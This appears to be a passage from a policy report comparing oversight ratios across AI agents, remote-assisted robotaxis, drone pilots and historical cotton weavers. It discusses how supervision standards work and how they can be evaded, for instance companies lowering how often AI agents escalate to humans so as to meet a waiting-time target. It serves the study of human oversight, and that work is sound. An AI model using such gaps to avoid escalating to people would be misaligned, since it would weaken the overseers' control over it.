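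A legislature could instead set a standard for the quality of supervision and let each company work out its own ratio. For example, the law could require that 95% of requests reach a person within a minute and that no overseer is busy more than 70% of the time. Inspectors could test this with a drill in which a third of the agents request help at once. The permitted ratio would adjust automatically as agents and tools improved, and small and large firms would both be judged by how long their agents wait for a person.

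The weakness of a legal standard for waiting times is that companies influence how often their agents ask for help. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable uses customer-service agents whose rules for passing a case to a person can be adjusted when staff are short. That is sensible for restaurant bookings, but under a legal standard any company could meet the target by telling its agents to ask less, or not at all. The regulator would also have to give agents cases that they ought to refer to a person, and check whether they do.

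## Remote operator ratios for robotaxis

China sets a fixed limit on the number of robotaxis per remote officer. California's legislators considered a similar limit for about three months in 2026, then dropped it and passed a law setting a standard for response times instead.

### China's limit of three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's guidelines generally require a driver or safety officer in the vehicle, but they make an exception that lets one remote officer oversee up to three taxis. Buses and coaches need someone on board regardless of how automated they are, and trucks need someone "in principle". Taxis also need someone on board unless they are fully autonomous. Companies may use remote officers for fully autonomous taxis only in designated areas and with the city's approval. Local transport departments may set stricter requirements than the national ones, so a city could lower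 the limit to two taxis per officer but could not raise it to four.

The officers must know the routes, handle emergencies and be able to take control of a vehicle, which from a distant desk presumably means driving it remotely. An officer can drive only one taxi at a time, and doing so leaves the other two unwatched. Even a limit of three taxis per officer therefore relies on emergencies rarely happening at the same time.

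The guidelines give inspectors some of the data they need to check the ratio. Vehicles must send key operating data to the company and the local authorities in real time, and they record any remote commands they receive. An inspector could use this data to count the taxis on the road and perhaps to see how often officers step in. But the data don't show how many officers are at their screens, so the inspector would also need staff rosters.

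### Waymo's 43 cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide on February 17, 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or 14 times China's limit, but Waymo's agents do a different job from the workers that limit covers.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The published replies, which begin with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, include a ten-page letter from Waymo. Waymo says its agents provide remote assistance, meaning that they advise a vehicle from a distance while it continues to drive itself. No agent watches a particular car or group of cars. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a question to an available agent, who might suggest a path around an obstacle or check whether the last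 passenger left a mess. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool.

Waymo's agents also can't take over a car, which Chinese officers must be able to do. At most, they can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, which Waymo says they have never done outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. The ratio of Waymo's cars to its agents therefore gives some indication of how long a car may have to wait for help, but doesn't measure how closely anyone is watching.

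Even for that purpose, 43 is a rough figure, because the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, says it is unclear how many of the 3,000 operate at any time. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or a combined 24,000 miles each hour. If moving cars average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, which is 23 per agent.

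Staff time per ride might be a fairer comparison. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. That is about 106 seconds of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Under China's limit, if it applies to officers on duty, a 20-minute ride gets at least 400 seconds. By this measure, the gap is about fourfold instead of 14-fold, although the Chinese officer is supposed to spend those seconds watching.

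Research on monitoring automated vehicles suggests that three per person may be too few. The Assembly committee describes a study by Bogg and Birrell in which supervisors who only observed the vehicles performed best with five and could cope with up to nine for a short time. With three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for trouble and handing over control unnecessarily. The study deliberately excluded remote driving, though, so a lower limit may still make sense for officers who have to be ready to drive. It also doesn't help determine how many cars Waymo's agents can serve, because their job doesn't involve monitoring cars.

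### How often the cars need help

Whether 43 cars per person is too many depends mostly on how often the cars ask for help and how long an answer takes. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents should be busy at most 70% of the time (the limit suggested by the drone studies), one agent can answer 84 requests an hour. That is enough for 84 cars if each asks once an hour, but only 14 if each asks every ten minutes.

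*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo wrote that how often its cars request help and its ratio of operators to vehicles are confidential, because competitors could learn from them. It also considers the raw number of requests uninformative, since the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions and staffing differently and that the figures could mislead.

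The last two objections are reasonable, but they are better reasons for a common definition than for secrecy. Companies could report, for example, how many times per 1,000 miles a car receives advice from a remote agent. Motional did disclose that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. Like any share, this figure doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

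The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's report contrasts this assurance with a finding by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant was available and answered the car's question, so the incident would count as successful supervision under any ratio. More staff would have helped only if the assistant was in a hurry. Markey's office asks instead whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information, or whether the assistant lacked an American driver's license. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local license.

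### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, many of Waymo's cars sent requests for help at the same time. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

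This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and the requests came in a spike. A backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first.

The Assembly committee counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may have been much lower because one car can stop several times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. In at least 63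 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

Afterwards, Waymo began to update its software so that its cars account for regional outages and cross dark intersections more decisively. At a hearing on March 2, it told the city's supervisors that it had also increased training for its emergency hotline staff and created a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to give them the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet, although two weeks earlier it had published figures of 70 operators and 3,000 cars.

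A strict ratio would probably have shortened the queue. A limit of five cars per person, applied to Waymo's whole fleet, would require 600 agents on duty instead of 70. Covering every hour of the week with people working 40 hours each would take about 2,500 employees instead of about 300, and on an ordinary day most of them would have little to do. The software update may prevent many of the same requests at far lower cost, but a ratio would still require just as many agents. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests can also make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. If the blackout had cut off all wireless communication, even 600 agents could not have helped.

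However, the update prepares the cars for another blackout, while an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions. Spare staff can answer questions that no engineer anticipated. This is a good reason to keep some staff in reserve, but it doesn't show that three or five is the right number.

### How California's ratio disappeared

Senator Dave Cortese introduced Senate Bill 1246 on February 19, 2026, two months after the blackout, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1246* (2026). The March 24 version allowed at most three robotaxis per remote assistant or remote driver "at all times", which settles the question about shifts that China's guidelines leave open. But it applied the same limit to assistants, who answer questions, and drivers, who drive the cars remotely. A state ratio would also need a rule for shared pools like Waymo's, because agents could count toward California's limit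 while helping cars in other states.

In May, Cortese amended the limit to five (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 1246*, 2026). This matches the optimum in Bogg and Birrell's study, which senators had probably seen because the Senate Committee on Transportation had described its results in April in *SB 1246* (2026). The committee also warned there that studies had produced values from two to 12 vehicles per person and that there was no agreed ideal.

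| | Version of March 24 | After the May 14 amendments | Law signed on September 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxis per remote worker | At most 3 | At most 5 | No limit |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time | Immediate dispatch, with state guidelines on arrival times due by July 1, 2028 |
| Clearing a stopped vehicle | Within 5 minutes, or 30 if it needs towing or field staff | Unchanged | Fine if it obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician |

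The California branch of SEIU, a service workers' union, sponsored the bill. Senator Dave Cortese argued that remote staff were responsible for dozens of vehicles each and that firefighters and police had no time to wait for them. In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, his office promised to end the practice of "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles", which is not quite what Waymo's agents do. SEIU also wanted the new remote jobs to be in the United States, because robotaxis replace human drivers there. A ratio guarantees jobs whether or not the cars need the help, so a union has a reason to want one even if it does little for safety.

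The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association replied that legislators should see how new state rules on emergency calls worked before putting a ratio into law. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* also objected that the bill contradicted both a 2024 law and rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was about to finish.

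In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis recommended deleting the ratio. It accepted that research supported five vehicles per assistant but said that the same research found higher numbers safe, that the vehicles would keep improving, and that a $5,000 penalty was too much for a new industry. The argument that higher numbers are safe is weak, because the study was about people watching cars and provides little evidence about assistants who answer questions. The argument that the vehicles will improve is better, since Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to.

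By July 1 the bill no longer contained the ratio. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) found only an unused definition of "autonomous passenger service vehicle" left over from it. The bill still kept important supporters. SEIU remained the sponsor, and Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, explains that the cities' association backed the bill because local emergency crews could otherwise be left to deal with stalled cars themselves.

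The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and its provisions take effect on July 1, 2028. The full text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, contains no ratio of remote workers to vehicles. The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), doesn't mention one either. GovBuddy's summary at the top of the same page as the full text states that companies need at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, but it evidently describes an early version of the bill.

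The law requires each company to have enough remote staff to respond "immediately" to every request for support, unless a wider network failure cuts off the car. It sets no ratio, but taken literally, this requirement is stricter than any ratio because it allows no queue. However, the law doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, and its new fines cover failing to send a technician and obstructing an emergency, but not this duty. For its other requirements, including this one, the DMV cannot renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

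The final law also dropped a requirement to keep records of how many remote staff are on duty. Companies must report how they respond to crashes, obstructions and calls from officials, and the DMV will publish quarterly statistics for each company. The law doesn't require companies to report how often cars signal for remote help during normal operation, the figure Markey could not get.

The DMV's 2024 draft rules asked each manufacturer to calculate and report the maximum number of vehicles that a remote driver or assistant could safely monitor, so each company would have chosen its own ratio, according to Lockridge (2024), in *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*. The department adopted its final rules on April 28, 2026. Sidley reports in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that they set training standards for both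 jobs but require a permit only for remote drivers, whereas the original proposal required one for assistants too. The final rules do not seem to impose a statewide ratio. Two months after the department adopted them, the Assembly committee urged legislators to see how companies complied with the DMV's rule on emergency calls before imposing a ratio.

### Response times instead of ratios

That rule gives companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency responders. It comes from the 2024 law, which took effect on July 1, 2026, and also covers a device in each car that lets responders talk to a remote operator. The operator must be able to stop the car, move it as directed or let the responder move it, so a company cannot comply by hiring people who only answer calls.

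A rule like this measures response time, which matters directly to emergency crews. The state doesn't have to decide which employees count as overseers or whether a parked car counts as a vehicle. But the 30-second limit applies only when an official calls. When a car asks its own company for help, the company has a vaguer duty to respond immediately, which it could meet by having its cars ask for help less often, as with AI agents.

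A company can meet a percentage target despite long delays on its worst days. The May version of the bill required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, so a company with 1,000 incidents a year could have been late to 100 of them. All 63 manual retrievals during the blackout could have taken hours, and the company might still have complied. A separate limit on the longest wait, or a percentage target for each day, would prevent this.

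Arrival times also depend on factors a company can't control. The Assembly committee called a fixed maximum unreasonable because nobody can predict traffic, and cited the 87 hours a year that the average Los Angeles driver loses to congestion. The law instead requires immediate dispatch and leaves arrival times to the DMV's guidelines. A technician who sets off at once from an hour away satisfies the dispatch requirement, so the guidelines largely determine how quickly help must arrive. When it writes them, the DMV must consider whether a company has enough technicians to handle several incidents at once, so staffing is judged for each company and area instead of being set by a single number for everyone.

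An inspector can check a ratio on an ordinary day, but a slow response to a disaster becomes visible only during the disaster. California's law partly addresses this by requiring companies to have enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions they expect. However, each company makes its own estimate, and one that doesn't foresee a citywide blackout will plan for too few sessions. Drills like those suggested for AI agents would be a better test.

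A regulator could also limit the number of cars according to how busy the remote staff are. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another center. A rule could require something similar, for instance that a company stop accepting new rides while requests from its cars have been waiting for more than 30 seconds. During the blackout, such a rule would have kept more cars from setting out into the dark intersections, although those already on the road would still have needed help.

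## Limits on drones per pilot

The United States has been loosening its limit on drones per pilot for about ten years. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited each pilot to one small drone at a time. It has since let one company assign up to 30 drones to a pilot, and in 2025 it proposed rules with no fixed ratio.

### One drone per pilot

The 2016 limit, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations, covers drones under 55 pounds and applies to pilots and to visual observers, who help the pilot watch the drone. Under FAA guidance, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, automation does not change the limit, so a drone that follows a programmed route counts the same as one the pilot steers by hand. The rule treats every drone as if its neglect time in the fan-out formula were zero.

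Under the rule's original wording, no person could "operate" more than one drone at a time. In American aviation law, a company that authorizes a flight also operates the aircraft, so the rule, taken literally, would have limited a whole delivery firm, even one with 50 pilots, to one drone at a time. The FAA changed the wording in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021). The current text, in eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), forbids anyone to manipulate the controls or act as the pilot in command of more than one drone at a time.

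### Waivers and the evidence for them

Companies can ask the FAA to waive the limit. Percepto (2023), whose drones inspect industrial sites, announced that the FAA would let one pilot fly up to 30 of them at once anywhere in the country. Until then, each of its pilots had flown one at a time. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, received a waiver for up to six per pilot (Design Development Today, *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*). Applicants choose how many drones to ask for, so a low number may only reflect a modest request, not a danger in flying more.

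Waivers also differ in scope. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for the delivery company Wing lifts only the one-drone limit, while its *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing's competitor Zipline also lets pilots fly drones they can't see. Each certificate names a person responsible for the flights. The FAA's common conditions for waivers require that person to make sure the crew know the terms and to keep proof of this for inspectors. The company's application also becomes part of the certificate, so the FAA can hold the company to the safeguards it described there.

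Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* includes a sample application that the FAA wrote for four identical drones. The sample's safety explanation covers the hazards of one scenario, and the law firm warns readers not to reuse it for others. In an FAA-funded project, the aviation company Anzen took a more systematic approach, deriving the number of drones per crew from an analysis of the crew's tasks and planning simulations and test flights to check the result.

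Seven companies instead deliver packages under the FAA's rules for small airlines, according to a meeting summary by the m:N Working Group (2025), in which officials, companies and researchers study how a few people can fly many drones. These companies need exemptions because the airline rules assume a pilot on board. One of them, UPS Flight Forward, asked to move its pilots to a center in Kentucky, from which they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. This required the FAA to amend five conditions of the company's existing exemption. The exemption has at least 63 conditions, so the FAA can adjust many things besides the number of drones per pilot.

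The best evidence on a real delivery service comes from an FAA-supported study of Wing's pilots, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez, Mallampati and colleagues, 2024). The pilots supervised drones from either 10 or 24 "nests", the bases from which the drones fly. In some trials one or two other aircraft came close, and in others the weather turned bad. The pilots' workload stayed low to moderate, and their performance did not get worse with more nests or more active drones. They were slightly more aware of the situation when more drones were in the air.

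This result is less surprising because Wing's drones navigate by themselves, and the pilots' main task in the study was to keep them away from other aircraft. A pilot has one helicopter to avoid whether five drones are near it or 15. When two aircraft approached, the pilots became less aware of the situation even though their measured workload was at its lowest, so a regulator checking only for overwork would have missed the problem.

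The finding supports a high ratio for Wing's service in the conditions the researchers tested. It doesn't show that one pilot could cope if a software fault affected drones from all 24 nests at once. However, regulators at the working group's meeting thought that people who supervise highly automated flights need regular tasks to stay alert. If they are right, giving each pilot very few drones could make supervision worse.

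### The proposed Part 108

On August 7, 2025, the FAA published a proposal known as Part 108, which would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. It would replace the pilot in command with two new positions, an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of the whole operation and flight coordinators who oversee the drones. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. That number could be three for one company and 50 for another.

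Someone still has to work out a number under a standard of this kind. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. One of the rule's writers told the working group that the agency had developed a checklist from research on how people and software handle emergencies and share information, and how closely a person must monitor each drone.

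The number of drones one person can safely manage also depends on how a company organizes its staff. At NASA's Langley Research Center, operators plan to hand over a drone in trouble to a colleague so that one person can concentrate on it. Suppose an operator can manage ten healthy drones but only one that has a fault. Ten may be a safe number if a colleague is free to take over the faulty drone, but an operator working alone would have to neglect the other nine to deal with it.

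The fixed numbers in Part 108 limit the size of a company's fleet. A company with a permit, the simpler form of approval, could have at most 100 active drones for package delivery, according to Nilsson. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a limit of 50 drones for demonstrations, one for recreational flying and no limit for test flights. A delivery company that wanted a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, which requires a safety management system, an approved training program and more oversight by the FAA. The delivery limit is therefore a threshold for extra duties, much like the thresholds for training AI models. The limits for demonstrations and recreation are maximums, because the FAA would not issue certificates for those uses.

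Drone companies objected. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports from an industry meeting that police and other public safety agencies already hold nationwide waivers with no limit on fleet size, and that some organizations run hundreds of drones under waivers. Most operators there said the proposal would force them to stop their current flights. They had an interest in saying so, and some could apply for a certificate, but a safe record with hundreds of drones is a fair reason to question a lower limit. Some participants also complained that parts of the proposal would return to one drone per supervisor. That is hard to reconcile with the flexible standard Nilsson describes.

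The FAA has until December 7, 2026, to issue the final Part 108 rule. It had not done so by December 3, and the White House had been reviewing the text since July 10, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or exemptions to fly more than one drone per pilot.

### Capping a fleet or capping a ratio

A fleet cap limits how many machines a company has, and a ratio limits how many each person looks after. Either can permit what the other forbids:

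| Company | Fleet cap of 100 drones | Ratio cap of 10 drones per coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 drones, 10 coordinators | Allowed | Allowed |
| 100 drones, 1 coordinator | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 1,000 drones, 100 coordinators | Forbidden | Allowed |

A ratio protects against overstretched staff, but a company can keep expanding its fleet by hiring more coordinators. A fleet cap limits the damage from a shared failure, though it doesn't prevent a company from overstretching its staff. If a faulty update brought down every drone a company owned, it would lose up to 100 drones under the fleet cap, but a company with 100 coordinators could lose 1,000 under the ratio. Those coordinators could do little if the update had also cut off their controls.

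Companies could also evade the two caps in different ways. A company with 1,000 drones could split into ten companies with 100 each, and each would meet the fleet cap even if they all used the same software. Splitting would not help with a ratio, but the company could count office staff as coordinators. A regulator worried about AI agents that fail together would want a fleet cap, and one worried about inattentive supervisors would want a ratio.

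### Ratios in Europe

European regulators also set the number case by case. A representative of Eurocontrol, the organization that coordinates European air traffic, told the m:N Working Group that a pilot or operator must be responsible for each flight, and that the ratio depends on the operator's certificate and a risk assessment. The regulator has to be convinced that the operation is safe, and limits flights according to the expected workload, including emergencies. Four drones per pilot is typical, and some companies have reached ten. In some operations, adding a second operator caused confusion because nobody had defined who did what.

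The same representative described a show in which two pilots flew 600 drones with the help of four observers and a project manager. New Zealand, by contrast, allows at most three drones per pilot for spraying crops. The approved ratios therefore range from one to 300:

| Operation | Drones per pilot |
| --- | --- |
| Small drones in the US without a waiver | 1 |
| Crop spraying in New Zealand | At most 3 |
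| Typical operations in Europe | 4 |
| Sunflower Labs' security drones | Up to 6 |
| Most ambitious delivery and inspection flights in Europe | 10 |
| Percepto's inspection drones | Up to 30 |
| The European drone show | 300 |

The show's two pilots can't have followed 300 drones each. In a drone show, software usually flies the drones through a choreography that people have prepared and tested, and the pilots mainly decide whether to start, continue or stop. Counting the whole crew lowers the ratio from 300 drones per person to 86, but readers can't tell from either ratio whether the pilots would notice a problem in time to stop the show.

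### One operator and a swarm

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a similar way of working under harder conditions in a program called OFFSET, in which teams directed mixed swarms of cheap ground vehicles and drones. One team describes its crew in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Over five large field experiments, a swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the group and sent them using software. A commander followed events but did not direct the swarm. If a vehicle had a fault, the operator could ask a "health engineer" to investigate or command that vehicle individually. A field operations officer and support staff kept the machines running.

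In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, the first author of the Wing study, and two colleagues measured the workload of the person who directed another OFFSET team's swarm. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. The operator completed the missions, although estimated workload frequently rose above their threshold for overload. This shows that one person can complete a mission with 100 vehicles, but it is weaker evidence that the person could have caught a serious mistake while overloaded.

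A ratio of 100 vehicles per operator can describe very different workloads. Suppose an operator orders 50 vehicles to surround a building. The operator chooses the building, the tactic and the moment, and software decides where each vehicle goes. If the operator sends 100 vehicles instead, the ratio doubles but the operator still makes the same three choices. Now suppose the operator divides the 100 vehicles into ten groups and sends each to a different building. The ratio stays at 100, but the operator has 30 choices to make and ten places to watch.

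When a pilot commands drones as a group, a limit would make more sense if it counted the groups with separate orders and the vehicles that need individual help. If 2% of the vehicles develop a fault, the engineer monitoring vehicle health has two problems to handle in a swarm of 100 and 20 in a swarm of 1,000. The total number of vehicles still matters because one bad order reaches all of them, but that is an argument for a cap on fleet size. The same problem arises when a manager sends one instruction to 100 AI agents.

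### Why aviation can revise its ratios

The FAA could move from one drone per pilot to 30 in some operations because it can find out who flew, how much they flew and what went wrong. Pilots under the 2016 rules need a certificate, which they can lose. They must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Part 108 would move much of this responsibility from individual pilots to companies. That makes sense when no pilot is steering, but the FAA would depend more on companies' own records.

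Zoldi reports that companies have made hundreds of thousands of flights over densely populated areas under existing approvals. If a company flies 300,000 times without seriously injuring anyone, the FAA can be about 95% confident that the risk is below one serious injury per 100,000 flights, provided that future flights are similar. But flights at ten drones per pilot are weak evidence about flights at 30. The FAA could approve 15, wait for the results and then consider 20, which is slower but gives it evidence about each step.

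A regulator of AI agents could copy the waivers, the named responsible person and the gradual increases, but accident reports would be harder to copy. People usually notice when a drone crashes into a car, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan by an agent may never learn of the mistake. A regulator that allowed more agents per overseer because nobody had reported errors might be rewarding overseers for missing them.

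## Machines per worker in labour history

Cotton mills raised the number of machines per worker long before the FAA did. In 1802 an American weaver worked one handloom. A century later a weaver ran seven or eight power looms and wove more than 25 times as much cloth per hour, according to Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008). Weavers in many places had a customary number of looms per worker, which has the same form as an overseer ratio, and they went on strike to defend it.

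### Why weavers could run more looms

A power loom weaves by itself until a thread breaks or the bobbin in its shuttle runs out of yarn, and then the weaver has to fix the problem. If two looms stop at once, one of them waits. Bessen models the job using the average running time between stops, the time each repair takes and the time a stopped loom waits. These are close to the neglect time, interaction time and waiting time in the fan-out formula.

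The model shows that the number of looms is an incomplete measure of workload, because faster looms need new bobbins more often. A bobbin held enough yarn for about 960 passes of the shuttle. At 130 passes a minute, a typical speed in the 1830s, a weaver with six looms would have had to replace a bobbin every 74 seconds. At 190 passes a minute, a speed mills reached by about 1900, the interval would have been 51 seconds.

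Bessen collected figures from American mills that made similar cloth:

| Year | Mills | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1835 | Lawrence Company | 1.84 | 3.9 |
| 1855 | Lawrence Company | 3.43 | 3.8 |
| 1879 | Five steam-powered mills | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 1901 | Three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 |

Rising wages gave mills a reason to buy more looms for each weaver, but Bessen calculates that this explains an increase of only about 12% over the century. Inventions explain roughly a doubling. One of them, the weft fork, stopped the loom when the crosswise yarn broke or ran out. Without it, the loom kept running until the weaver noticed, who then had to wind it back, sometimes by hundreds of passes. The weft fork solved a difficulty that drone operators also had, as they lost most time to problems they had not noticed.

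Bessen attributes much of the remaining increase to weavers' skill. The best evidence comes from one room of the Lawrence Company's mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, which kept largely the same 144 looms from 1835 to 1855 while the number per weaver almost doubled. In 1842 the company moved its weavers from two looms to three. They couldn't keep up at first, and the Lowell mills slowed the looms by about 15%. About a year and a half later the looms were back at their old speed and produced nearly as much cloth as before.

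By January 1843 the company had also cut the rate it paid for each piece of cloth by 28%. A weaver who kept three looms at their old output therefore earned about 8% more than before for making 50% more cloth. If each loom produced 15% less, the weaver earned about 8% less than before.

Some historians think the company just made its weavers work harder. Bessen replies that output per weaver should then have been highest in the first months, when the old piece rate still applied, but it did not clearly rise until early 1844. This is good evidence that skill mattered, though it comes from a single room and the weavers may also have worked harder. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012), adds that better workers spent less time monitoring their looms. A limit based on how much monitoring a loom needed in 1835 would therefore have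 been out of date by 1855, even if the looms had stayed the same.

### The same looms in different countries

Around 1910 a weaver in New England ran eight plain looms, a weaver in Britain 3.8 and a weaver in China 1.5. Clark (1987) collected these figures in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* and ruled out better machines as the explanation for the differences, because most mills outside North America bought their machines from Britain and many also hired British managers.

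Low wages can make it sensible to employ more people per machine, but only if the machine then produces more. Clark calculates that this effect could explain at most about 15% of China's extra workers. Differences in experience could explain about 8% of the gap between China and New England. The workers did not seem less able, either. About 28% of the workers in the northern American mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, and mills in those countries used three to six times as many workers per machine.

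Clark concludes that something in the local environment or culture determined how many machines each worker ran, but can't say what it was. Bessen thinks Clark overlooks that weavers learn to run more looms only when a mill assigns them more. A weaver could spend 20 years with two looms and never learn to run four. Where wages were low, a mill had little reason to accept the lost output while weavers learned, because it would save little on labor afterwards.

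Bessen's explanation fits the figures well, but custom must have mattered too, because in several countries managers wanted to assign more looms and weavers refused. The number they fought over depended on what was normal locally:

| Country | Plain looms per weaver, about 1910 | The dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 3.8 | Six looms instead of four |
| France | 2.8 | Four instead of three |
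| Mexico | 2.5 | Four instead of three |
| Russia | 2.0 | Three instead of two |
| India | 1.9 | Two instead of one |

Limits on machines per worker varied from place to place, which suggests that they were not set by what a person could physically manage. Spinners in Bombay, for example, told a visitor in the 1920s that it would be unfair to tend more machines when so many men were looking for work.

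British unions had limited the number of looms per weaver but not the speed of the looms, and mills got more cloth from each weaver by running them faster. Bessen cites a 1912 study that attributes the faster speeds partly to the unions' resistance to more looms. British looms produced about 6.1 yards an hour and American ones 5.2, so a New England weaver, who ran 2.1 times as many looms as a British weaver, wove only about 1.8 times as much cloth.

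### The more-looms dispute in Lancashire

Most weavers in Lancashire, the center of the British cotton industry, still ran four looms each in the late 1920s, when exports were falling and mills were closing. In November 1928 employers in the town of Burnley asked the weavers' union to let them try eight looms per weaver. The union agreed to a one-year trial from April 1929. Socialist Standard's *What the Cotton Lock-out Means* quotes the terms from a statement by the weavers' union in nearby Nelson. Ten firms could each use up to 4% of their looms for the trial. Those looms had to run more slowly, with better yarn and larger bobbins, and make only one ordinary type of cloth. Other workers were to take over sweeping, oiling and carrying.

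These terms were sensible because each reduced the work per loom. The Nelson union complained that employers soon sped up the looms, went back to inferior yarn and wove other kinds of cloth. Socialist Standard was not a neutral source, and a Burnley newspaper reported better cloth, fewer broken threads and higher earnings. But nobody seems to have kept a record that both sides trusted. When the weavers asked for results, the employers reportedly said they had a lot of material they could "make neither head nor tail of". Hansard (1930) records that four days after the trial ended, the minister responsible for trade told Parliament he had no detailed information about it.

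Burnley's weavers had already voted by 21,109 to 1,113 against the eight-loom system. The trial had generally shown that one person could run eight looms, according to Cottontown's *Crisis in the Industry*, a local history of the trade in Blackburn. The weavers objected that the proposed pay did not cover the extra effort and that many of them would lose their jobs. A shed with 1,000 looms needs 250 weavers at four looms each but only 125 at eight. More than half of Blackburn's workers were unemployed in June 1930.

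Employers across the county closed their mills in January 1931 to force the change, but gave up after four weeks. Individual mills then made their own arrangements, and by the summer of 1932 more than 40 mills in Blackburn were paying less than the county's agreed rates. Some had moved to six looms, but most had only cut wages, which was quicker. In June the employers ended all their joint agreements with the unions. More than 150,000 workers went on strike for four weeks that summer, according to North West Labour History's *The Calling of the 1932 Cotton Strike*.

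The settlement made six looms per weaver the main system. Weavers would earn about 20% more for running 50% more looms, so their pay per loom fell by a fifth. Few mills adopted the system as intended. Some kept four looms per weaver, a number that was supposed to protect weavers' pay, but paid the new six-loom rates, which cut earnings by about a fifth without any change in the work.

Neither four nor six looms per weaver lasted. Automatic looms, which let one weaver run 20 to 25 machines, had existed since the 1890s, but Lancashire's employers had mostly avoided the expense. In *'Productivity on the Cheap'?*, Bowden and Higgins (1999) argue that the industry gave up schemes with more long-term potential for modest ones because it wanted to keep cooperating. Blackburn's mills installed large numbers of automatic looms between 1948 and 1950, when they were short of weavers and the new machines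 threatened few jobs.

### The American stretch-out

American mills adopted automatic looms much earlier, so their weavers already ran far more machines. According to The American Promise's *Textile Workers Strike for Better Wages and Working Conditions*, a worker who tended 30 looms in 1920 was responsible for 90 or more by 1929. Workers called this the "stretch-out".

Managers argued that the job had changed. They gave the simpler tasks to lower-paid workers and had the weaver patrol a whole room of machines. When efficiency experts reorganized Saxon Mills in South Carolina in 1927, the weaver Charles Putnam went from tending 26 looms to tending three times as many, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia. The mill also docked weavers' pay for defects in the cloth, and the weavers blamed those defects on machines that ran too fast.

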